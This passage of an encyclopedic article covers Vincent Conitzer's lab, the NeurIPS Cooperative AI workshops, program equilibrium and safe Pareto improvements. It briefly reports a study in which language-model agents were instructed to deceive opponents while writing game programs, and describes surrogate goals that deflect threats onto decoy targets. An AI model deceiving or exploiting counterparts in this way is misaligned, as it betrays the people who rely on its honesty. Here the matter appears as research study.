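# Vincent Conitzer and FOCAL at the Cooperative AI Workshops and Summer Schools

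## Conitzer's part in the NeurIPS Cooperative AI workshops

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help agents, human or artificial, reach outcomes that are better for all of them. It borrows from machine learning and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The first workshop under that name took place online on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main annual AI research conferences. A second took place at NeurIPS 2021.

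Vincent Conitzer, an organizer of the first workshop, is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He received his doctorate there in 2006, then spent more than fifteen years at Duke University, where he was a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy. His Carnegie Mellon profile page, *Vincent Conitzer*, also lists him as Head of Technical AI Engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. He directs Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which began in 2022. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds research in the field and runs the cooperative AI summer schools, provided part of the lab's founding money.

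Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, his doctoral student from 2018, have worked on two ideas closely tied to the lab. One is program equilibrium, a kind of cooperation possible between computer programs that can read each other's code before they act. The other is the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents play or bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever the original play would have been. The NeurIPS workshops were an early chance for both ideas to reach newcomers, but nothing in their published schedules or paper lists indicates that either did.

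### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game, in this sense, is a set of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
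| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switched to cooperating while the other still defected would drop from 1 to 0. The game has no other equilibrium, because either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting when both cooperate, and a lone cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

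A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, since both players' payoffs rise from 1 to 3. If only one player switches to cooperating, the change is not a Pareto improvement, because that player loses 1 while the other gains 4. Both players can see that mutual cooperation is better, but neither can reach it alone. Promises don't help much, because a player whose promise is believed gets 5 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it. This is a commitment problem, in which both players would gain if they could bind themselves but have no way to do so.

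Other games have several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and neither gains by switching alone. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which equilibrium the players will reach, and it gets harder when they prefer different ones, as bargainers usually do.

Conitzer brings this to AI because software increasingly deals with other software, with little room for a person to step in. In his statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer* page, he warns that systems which stubbornly pursue their own objectives risk "familiar game-theoretic tragedies", such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He adds that designers can make AI agents "fundamentally unlike strategic human agents", an option he considers neglected. A program, unlike a person, can perhaps show a rival its source code. His stock example of machines interacting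 badly is the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow Jones index collapsed for no good fundamental reason. He used it in a July 2024 talk, Conitzer (2024), *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, which he opened by saying that the hosts had asked him to represent the Cooperative AI community "a little bit as well".

### The workshop of 12 December 2020

The official NeurIPS page, *Cooperative AI* (2020), lists Conitzer as one of nine organizers, with Thore Graepel, Dario Amodei, Allan Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Sarit Kraus, Kate Larson and Yoram Bachrach. They wanted the field of AI, and machine learning in particular, to take up cooperation as an explicit class of problems. The examples in their statement of aims range from highway driving to disarmament and climate change. They proposed organizing research around the abilities that cooperation requires: understanding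 other agents, communicating with them, making cooperative commitments, and negotiating bargains and institutions.

A longer version of the aims on the Cooperative AI Foundation's site is closer to FOCAL's later interests. It suggests that the research might extend to trusted hardware and cryptography "to address problems in commitment and communication". An agent that could prove which code it was running would have one way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The aims also include studying the harm that cooperative skill can do through exclusion, collusion and coercion.

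The call for papers had ten topics, among them "resolving commitment problems" and "negotiation and bargaining agents". Work on program equilibrium would have fitted under the first and SPIs under the second. The workshop's pages do not list what each of the nine organizers did, so they do not show whether Conitzer proposed the commitment topic. He and Tuomas Sandholm, his doctoral advisor, had written an influential paper on computing the best strategy to commit to, and he later held a National Science Foundation grant on commitment in games. But commitment is also a standard subject in political science and economics, and other organizers and speakers knew it well.

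Graepel and Dafoe opened the program with a talk on open problems in the field, and five invited talks followed. Peter Stone spoke on teams of robots or programs that must work together without prior coordination. Kraus described agents that assist human operators, such as the remote specialists who supervise treatment in patients' homes. William Isaac asked whether cooperation could make AI fairer.

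The remaining two talks bear more directly on FOCAL's concerns. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, split cooperation problems into two types. In the first, the game is fixed and the players need to reach a good outcome, which Fearon identified with equilibrium selection. In the second, someone designs the rules, which economists call mechanism design. He thought it was fairly clear how AI could help with the first type, but less clear how it could help with the second. Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, argued that third parties who enforce rules are critical to extensive human cooperation, and that two-sided commitments and reciprocity alone cannot explain it. Her position is in tension with program equilibrium, in which two programs cooperate based on what they can verify about each other, without an enforcer.

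Conitzer and Amodei are the only two of the nine organizers who don't appear in the workshop's schedule. The other seven are listed as speakers, as a panel moderator (Larson) or in the welcome and closing remarks. Conitzer did review submissions, and the foundation thanks him on its page as one of 49 reviewers. His curriculum vitae lists him as a co-chair of the workshop, which matches the list of organizers. He may have had more influence than the page suggests, since a schedule doesn't record what someone said at a virtual poster session or in planning calls.

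The foundation lists 20 accepted papers and four more that had spotlight talks. No title mentions program equilibrium or SPIs, though a paper may discuss an idea that its title leaves out. Neither Conitzer nor Oesterheld is an author of any of the papers, but some have links to Conitzer or his research. Sandholm and his student Gabriele Farina had two papers on coordinated strategies and correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal helps players to coordinate. Elías Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied whether people cooperate more in a dilemma when they delegate their play to autonomous agents. Their paper is perhaps the closest to work on SPIs, which also starts from people who hand their play to agents. Rachel Freedman, whose undergraduate thesis Conitzer had supervised at Duke, co-wrote a spotlight paper on how AI assistants should learn what people want.

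### The second workshop

The second workshop, on 14 December 2021, had an entirely new committee, which did not include Conitzer. The call for papers, which Bullard (2021) circulated as *NeurIPS 2021 Workshop*, lists Edward Hughes of DeepMind, Natasha Jaques of Google Brain and Berkeley, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, and Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown of Facebook AI Research. Hughes, Jaques and Bullard had reviewed papers for the first workshop.

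This time the organizers gave the day two themes. The first was how to give AI systems an incentive to cooperate, including in bargaining. The second was how agents can coordinate once they all have an incentive to, for instance when an AI system is paired with a partner it has never trained with. The new committee kept "resolving commitment problems" in the call and added "equilibrium computation", on which Conitzer had published for nearly two decades.

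Yet the schedule in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) lists no talk by him. The invited speakers were Bo An, Michael Muthukrishna, Pablo Samuel Castro, Ariel Procaccia, Dorsa Sadigh and Nika Haghtalab, on subjects from cultural evolution to payment systems. The paper list has four best papers and 31 other accepted papers. Again, no title mentions program equilibrium or SPIs, and neither Conitzer nor Oesterheld is an author. "Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI", by Julian Stastny and colleagues, is the closest in theme, because two parties who both want to cooperate but disagree about what is fair face something like the bargaining failures that SPIs are meant to make less harmful.

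This second absence is more significant than the first because Oesterheld and Conitzer had presented their paper on SPIs at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, in May 2021, seven months before the workshop. The idea was already in print and could easily have come up. The workshop also ran a mentorship scheme that paired senior researchers with junior ones who planned to submit a paper, generally people less than three years into a doctorate. It was the part of either event most plainly designed to bring in new researchers. The page does not name the mentors or reviewers for 2021, so Conitzer may have been one of them.

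Conitzer did speak at a different NeurIPS workshop in December 2021, the Workshop on Learning in Presence of Strategic Behavior, according to his curriculum vitae, which runs to the summer of 2022 and so covers both Cooperative AI workshops. He spoke about designing classifiers when the people being assessed can withhold or alter their data. Sadigh joined him for a discussion afterwards, and Stone moderated. Both had also been speakers at the Cooperative AI workshops.

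A month later, in January 2022, Conitzer gave the inaugural seminar in the series New Directions in Cooperative AI, with the computer scientists Edith Elkind and Joe Halpern as discussants. It is the first talk on his list of talks at an event with "cooperative AI" in its name. His title was "AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us". He gave a talk under that title ten times between October 2021 and July 2022, including at DeepMind's safety seminar and at a summer program for researchers from other disciplines.

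### After the workshops: contests at NeurIPS

No third NeurIPS workshop seems to have used the Cooperative AI name. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Events* page listed only a first and a second as of April 2026. A related workshop at NeurIPS 2023 ran under another title, *Multi-Agent Security*. Its organizers were Christian Schroeder de Witt, an early recipient of the foundation's funding, and five colleagues, but not Conitzer. The April list doesn't show whether there is a third Cooperative AI workshop in December 2026, for which NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops across three cities.

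CAIF turned instead to running contests at the conference. With Google DeepMind and MIT, it ran the Melting Pot contest as part of NeurIPS 2023. Melting Pot is a suite of simulated environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared world. Entrants had to build agents that could handle a range of mixed-motive problems, where the players' interests partly agree and partly clash, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind presented the contest at the *AI Summit* of the Program on Negotiation, a negotiation research center at Harvard. He contrasted multi-agent research with what he called "solipsistic" approaches, which ignore interactions between agents.

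Conitzer co-authored the paper on the contest that appeared at NeurIPS 2024. His profile at Carnegie Mellon University lists another paper on cooperation, "Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium", published in the NeurIPS proceedings. The contest has little to do with program equilibrium. In its description, CAIF asks for agents that learn to cooperate and does not mention agents that inspect one another's code.

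A second contest, Concordia, followed at NeurIPS 2024, with Berkeley and University College London as additional partners. Its players were language models instead of agents trained to play games, and they acted in text-based worlds that CAIF compares to tabletop role-playing games. A contest involves newcomers more actively than a day of talks, but it mainly teaches them about the problem the organizers have set.

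### FOCAL's founding and Conitzer's ties to CAIF

Both workshops took place before FOCAL existed. In February 2022, Carnegie Mellon University announced in *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* that Conitzer would return from Duke to lead the lab, which would study how to make AI systems cooperate with each other and with people. CAIF gave $500,000, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research (the university writes "Center for"), a Swiss funder, gave $3 million. Conitzer's curriculum vitae lists both grants as starting in January 2022 and lasting three to five years.

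The lab grew out of Conitzer's existing work. From 2018, a $400,000 National Science Foundation grant had paid for research on designing preferences, beliefs and identities for AI, and from 2019 he taught tutorials on that subject at major AI conferences. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in its *Announcements*, said the new lab was to create foundations of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation. In his December 2023 talk *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2023), he described the lab's main worry as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction".

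Conitzer was already advising CAIF when FOCAL received the foundation's first major grant. He has been an advisor since 2021, listed on his curriculum vitae as its "first core advisor", and in November 2021 he sat on a panel that introduced the foundation to the public. Neither announcement of the grant mentions his advisory role. In a field this small, it isn't odd for a young foundation to fund a prominent researcher who advises it, but CAIF's praise for the lab is praise from a partner.

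Conitzer's Carnegie Mellon profile still listed him as a CAIF advisor in May 2026, and he and Oesterheld have both lectured at the foundation's summer schools. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), CAIF's first technical report, has more than forty authors, including Conitzer and Oesterheld. Hadfield and Larson, who organized the 2020 workshop with Conitzer, are also authors, as are Hughes and Foerster from the 2021 committee.

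## Program equilibrium: cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

In his talk "AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us", Conitzer argues that AI agents can fall into tragedies like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but might also be able to cooperate in ways that people can't. Designers can copy an AI agent, simulate it and open up its code, none of which they can do with a person. In the abstract for his January 2022 seminar, *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (Conitzer, 2022), he adds that many of researchers' intuitions about games, decisions and beliefs "start to fall short" with such agents.

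### How well-designed agents can fail

One example Conitzer gave an audience in December 2023 was a genetics book on Amazon whose two sellers had left their pricing to software. One program set its price just below the rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times the rival's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter, and the book reached $24 million before somebody intervened.

Careless design explains that case, but *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld, describes a harder one. Two agents each supply part of a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. People care only about the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that supplies the lower quality, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6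 gets 10, because it loses one point of quality and gains two points of bonus. The other agent then does best by dropping to 5, and the same reasoning applies at each lower level. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each agent gets 2 and the service is worth nothing to people.

A bonus of 4 is large next to a top quality of 7, but the same thing happens in the slides for Conitzer's talk *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, where qualities go up to 100 in steps of 10 and the bonus is 22. An agent gains by undercutting whenever half the bonus is worth more than one step of quality. With finer steps, the bonus can be as small as one likes, so giving each agent nearly the right goal is not enough.

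Language models don't always play this way. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate in two ordinary games. But the result depends on the prompt and the model, and most models can follow an explicit instruction to play the selfish best response. An owner who wants an agent to bargain hard has a reason to give that instruction.

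### Copies, simulations and visible code

Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two will presumably do the same thing, so cooperating should bring 3 and defecting 1. Philosophers have long disputed whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the option that would be the best news, which here is cooperation. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what its choice brings about, and since its choice doesn't cause the copy's, it should defect.

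The possibility of being in a simulation gives AI agents another reason to cooperate. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the trust game, one player can send $10 to another, who receives $30 and may return some of it. A selfish recipient keeps everything, so a sender who expects this sends nothing. But an AI recipient may be in a simulation that the sender is running to find out whether it would return money. It then has to return money in the simulation to get the $30 in reality. How much it should return depends on how likely it is to be in a simulation, and there is no agreed method for working that out.

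Visible code avoids both problems. The people who write the programs can treat the choice of program as a move in a game and analyze it with ordinary game theory.

People are partly transparent too. In Daniel Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of governments, whose laws and constitutions outsiders can read. A rule against negotiating with terrorists is a bit like a line of source code. AI agents and human institutions therefore differ partly in degree, but outsiders can't run a government like a program to see what it would do.

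### Tennenholtz's program game

The term "program equilibrium" comes from Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program to a shared computer, which runs them all. Each program can read the others' text before choosing an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Let Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ) be player i's expected payoff when the players submit programs p₁ to pₙ. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player i can raise Uᵢ by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

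His solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is one line long: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect. If both players submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent defects. The player who switched then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 3. Three earlier writers, beginning with the economist Preston McAfee in 1984, had found the same program.

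Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, known as a folk theorem. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the most the player can secure when all the others try to keep it as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, since a player can always defect. Under the theorem, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if some choice of strategies produces it and it gives every player at least their minimum. In his proof, all players submit the same program, which contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player. If one player's text differs, the others carry out the punishment for that player.

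The theorem allows good outcomes, but also many lopsided ones. Suppose one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.8. Both get more than 1, so a pair of programs can make this arrangement an equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too, since a player whose opponent submits "always defect" can't get more than 1.

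Matching text is fragile, however. An extra space breaks the match, and so does an equivalent wording such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate". Two players who can talk beforehand could agree on a text, but two companies that build agents separately are very unlikely to write identical code. Programs can also exploit looser text checks. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament, held around 2014, in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

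### Oesterheld's program

One remedy is to look for proofs instead of matching text. Barasz and colleagues studied programs that do this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The simplest one cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though the reasoning looks circular. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if you can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then you can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate". If it were provable, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so it would be true. By the theorem, it is therefore provable, and both copies do cooperate. The method is difficult to use in practice because it is hard to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

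A simpler idea is to run the opponent's program and copy its action. This works against many opponents, but two such programs that meet will each start running the other, and neither will ever finish. The solution in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, is to add a small chance ε of not looking:

1. With probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and do what it does.

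If ε = 0.1 and the program plays against a copy of itself, it will probably simulate the copy, which will probably simulate the first program, and so on. Each program has a one-in-ten chance of cooperating without simulating its opponent, so the chain ends after nine simulations on average. The last program cooperates and each program above it copies the move it simulated, so both players cooperate and get 3. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, except that here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

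An opponent that always defects gets 5 in the one case in ten when the program cooperates blindly. In the other nine, the program simulates its defection and copies it, so the opponent gets 1. Its expected payoff is 5(0.1) + 1(0.9) = 1.4, against 3 for cooperating. Occasional defection also does worse than cooperating, because an opponent that defects with probability q has an expected payoff of 3 − 0.7q − 0.9q², which falls as q rises. With these payoffs, the probability of blind cooperation, ε, must be no more than one third, or an opponent could do better by defecting occasionally.

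The table gives the other player's expected payoff against each kind of program.

| The other player submits | Against the text-matching program | Against Oesterheld's program (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | 3 | 3 |
| The same program, reworded | 1 | 3 |
| "Always cooperate" | 0 | 3 |
| "Always defect" | 1 | 1.4 |

The second row shows the main advantage of Oesterheld's program. It responds to the other program's behavior, so the wording of that program's code makes no difference. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this program and the proof-based program cooperate with each other, whereas the text-matching program defects against both.

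In the third row, Oesterheld's program gets 3 against an unconditional cooperator, though it could get 5 by defecting. When Filan called this "pretty sad", Oesterheld answered that a rival designer who understood the game would seldom submit such a naive program. Such a designer might also pick at random between an unconditional cooperator and programs that check how their opponent treats unconditional cooperators, which would make exploiting the cooperator risky. Oesterheld also concedes that "robust" has no formal definition here, which a game theorist found strange when he presented later work at a conference.

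### The limits of simulation

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the later work, starts from the problem that the 2018 program can run forever when there are three players. If each program simulates both of the others nine times out of ten (ε = 0.1), every simulation starts 1.8 more on average, and the chance that the process ever ends is only one in nine.

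Their improved program first draws a random number that sets how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. It then simulates the other programs only in those earlier rounds, by controlling the random numbers they receive. Each level of simulation has fewer rounds left, so the process must end. If all the programs can also read one shared stream of random numbers, they can reach any outcome the folk theorem allows, provided every player does strictly better than the guaranteed minimum.

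Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can fail to reach payoffs that the folk theorem allows. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates both hire a lawyer, they can force a split that leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer isn't enough to stop a defector. The folk theorem allows 10 each, because any two pirates can hold the third to 9. But if the first pirate's program defects only some of the time, the other two programs simulate it separately, with different random numbers, so one may hire a lawyer when the other doesn't. The first pirate then gets more than 10 on average. Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness, no program in a broad class of simulation-based programs can secure 10 each in this example.

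Text matching doesn't have this problem, because both of the other pirates see the altered text and punish together. So in games like this one, designers who can't share random numbers have to give up either some robustness or some of the good outcomes.

### Similarity-based cooperation

Oesterheld and Conitzer have also studied agents with far less information. Their 2023 NeurIPS paper with three colleagues is about similarity-based cooperation, in which agents see only how similar they are, not one another's code. An agent might cooperate if the measured difference is small and defect if it is large. A stray space need not prevent cooperation, as it does in text matching. But cooperation still depends on similarity, which Oesterheld's 2018 program doesn't require. Two very different agents that were both ready to cooperate could discover that about each other by simulation but miss it if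 they judged by similarity.

In his December 2023 talk, Conitzer called the basic idea of cooperation through transparent code "probably very brittle" and said that Oesterheld had a paper at that year's NeurIPS on achieving such cooperation in actual learning systems. Oesterheld discussed the approach in 2023 on AXRP, Filan's podcast about risks from AI, including how sensitive it is to noise and whether such agents are too cliquish.

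### Would real agents meet the conditions?

Program equilibrium requires agents that can inspect each other, but many owners don't want their agents inspected. Trading firms hide their algorithms because one firm's gain is mostly another's loss. Oesterheld expects openness where both sides can gain from it. He and Conitzer give the example of two charitable funds run by AI, each with $10,000 to give. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting climate change at 2 units, whichever fund gives it, and a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. Each gets 30,000 units of value if both give locally and 40,000 if both give to fight climate change. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and donors may already be asking the funds to publish their code.

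Publishing code is less informative when the agent is a neural network, because its workings are hard to interpret. Simulating the agent avoids this problem, but only if its owner provides a working copy. Cooper and colleagues mention that the programs could instead be prompts that people write and language models interpret. The players would then need to show each other only their prompts.

It is harder to guarantee that the program on display is the one that runs. A player who displays the text-matching program but secretly runs "always defect" gets 5, and simulation doesn't prevent this, because the opponent simulates the program on display. Tennenholtz rules this out by assuming that the shared computer that shows the programs also runs them. He notes that this computer doesn't have to be the one that carries out the chosen actions, so players might also have to be bound to what their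 programs choose. Real counterparts include smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain as published, and the trusted hardware mentioned in the 2020 workshop's aims. A neutral host could also run the programs, but it would resemble the third-party enforcer that Hadfield thought cooperation needs. Conitzer's slides end with open questions, including how realistic and robust such designs are.

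Even with perfect transparency, the players may aim at different equilibria. Suppose each submits a text-matching program for the lopsided deal above, with itself as the one who cooperates only 60% of the time. Each program defects because the other's text doesn't match, and both players get 1. Conitzer and Oesterheld call equilibrium selection "important and understudied", and safe Pareto improvements are one response to it. They also report that standard learning algorithms tend to end up at mutual defection in program games, even though good equilibria exist.

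### Language models in program games

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this research. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), which CAIF partly funded, had language models read and write them. In the reading test, models saw the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with gibberish. This is good evidence that models can follow a strategy's logic and don't just recognize a familiar label such as "tit for tat". But they did worse on strategies that use randomness, as Oesterheld's program does. The test also leaves out the harder question of how a program would treat an opponent that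 is reading it.

In the writing test, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for a game of collecting coins on a grid. Over ten stages, they could revise their programs after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some had instructions to maximize their own payoff, some (the cooperative agents) to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried more tricks but didn't do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two types.

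The researchers then simulated evolution, in which more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. The starting mix determined which one prevailed, making this another case of equilibrium selection.

This cooperation may have owed little to reading code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled into simple variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of play. Because each program played ten rounds, it could reciprocate its opponent's earlier moves without reading any code. A single-round game would be a better test of program equilibrium, since a program could then make its cooperation conditional only by reading its opponent's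 code.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, and credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with doing so first. Its experiments include a foraging environment, which is more complex than the payoff tables used in most of the theory.

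## Safe Pareto improvements: gains that do not depend on how agents bargain

Suppose two people ask their AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second. Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get 0. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) use this game in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* to show that agents can fail to agree even when they can read each other's code. If each side thinks the other's program will probably give way to a firm demand, its best choice is a program that always insists on its own favorite slot. When both sides choose such programs, the assistants don't agree and both people get 0.

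Agreement on any of the slots is an equilibrium, and game theory has no accepted way to predict which one, if any, the assistants will reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "unsolved and probably unsolvable". A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) changes the game so that a failure to agree does less damage, without solving equilibrium selection.

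### From surrogate goals to SPIs

The idea of safe Pareto improvements began with surrogate goals, a way of dealing with threats. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal that a designer gives an agent so that anyone who threatens the agent will target that goal instead of what its principal (the person or organization it acts for) values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while employed at the center, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

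For example, suppose a company's agent would pay a ransom to stop a criminal from deleting customer records. The company makes the agent care slightly more about a useless file of random digits than about the records. A criminal who understands the agent will now threaten the file, because that threat works slightly better. If the agent pays, the company loses about as much as before. If the agent refuses and the criminal carries out the threat, the company loses only the useless file. The criminal is no worse off, because the agent gives in as readily as before.

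Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned this into a general theory of games that principals play through delegates. A journal version followed in October 2022. In their notation, Γ is the original game and Π(Γ) is the outcome the delegates would reach in it. The principals can limit the delegates to some of the available actions and give them different payoffs to pursue, which creates a new game, Γˢ. If u stands for the payoffs that the principals themselves care about, Γˢ is an SPI on Γ when, for every principal,

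u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The SPI is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better. The principals only need to know that Π(Γˢ) would be at least as good as Π(Γ), not what Π(Γ) is.

### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, geologists have found oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to raise an army. Each cell gives Aliceland's payoff first.

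| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade a country without one, so each commission does better with an army whatever the other does. This leaves only the four cells at the top left, where both countries have armies. Each commission wants to demand the desert and have the other yield, but if both demand it, they fight a war in which each country loses 3.

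Under the SPI, both parliaments forbid their commissions from raising an army. A clash of demands without armies is worth 1 to each country, but the parliaments tell their commissions to treat it as worth −3, perhaps by tying the commissions' pay to that value.

| What the commissions do | Original game, with armies | SPI, as the commissions score it | SPI, for the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
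| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The change affects the countries' results only when both commissions demand the desert, and then each country gains 4. If the commissions would clash with probability p, each country's expected gain is 4p, which is 0.4 at 10% and 2 at 50%. If they would never clash, the gain is 0 and neither country loses anything. Both parliaments can therefore accept the change even if they disagree about p or have no idea what it is.

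The false score of −3 is essential. If the commissions used the countries' real payoffs in the game without armies, demanding would be better than yielding, whatever the other side did. Both would demand and each country would get 1, which is worse for a country that would have got 2 in the original game.

### Why delegates should play both games alike

The guarantee needs two assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action (one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does), and removing such actions doesn't affect their choices. Second, they play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one becomes the other when you rename the actions and, for each player, multiply the payoffs by a positive number and add a constant.

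In the Demand Game, the first assumption removes the options without an army from the original game. The four remaining cells have the same numbers as the game the commissions play under the SPI. By the second assumption, both commissions demand the desert in the new game exactly when they would have gone to war in the original.

To show that delegates could satisfy both assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine delegates who look up what to do in a book. The delegates first cross out any dominated actions, then find the page for the remaining game. Isomorphic games share a page, so the delegates follow the same advice in all of them.

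Real delegates may be less consistent. The first assumption can fail if the delegates can make further commitments of their own or will meet again. Cooperation is a dominated action in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but players who meet repeatedly may have good reason to cooperate. The second can fail if labels matter, as they do when people settle on a focal point, an option that stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating such context as extra information, separate from the game. The assumption would then either not apply where context matters or require some way to translate the context along with the actions. This protects the theory but limits where it can be used. A human commission might well be more willing to make demands when it knows that nobody will die, whatever its contract says. The assumption is easier to accept for software whose designers can set its goals directly.

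Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) extend this reasoning to anyone who must choose which game other people will play. They start from assumptions about how the outcomes of one game correspond to those of another, then chain these assumptions together. In their example, the first game is a version of Chicken with an extra, dominated action. The second game removes that action, and the third doubles every payoff in the second and then adds 4. The players should therefore reach matching outcomes in all three games, and both do better in the third than in the first, whichever equilibrium they choose.

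Deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete for arbitrary assumptions, so probably no method is fast in every case. But for a natural class of assumptions, including the two above, simple step-by-step inference finds every safe improvement that the assumptions imply. Designers of auctions or voting rules could use this to compare rules that have several equilibria.

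### Ordinary Pareto improvements and program equilibria

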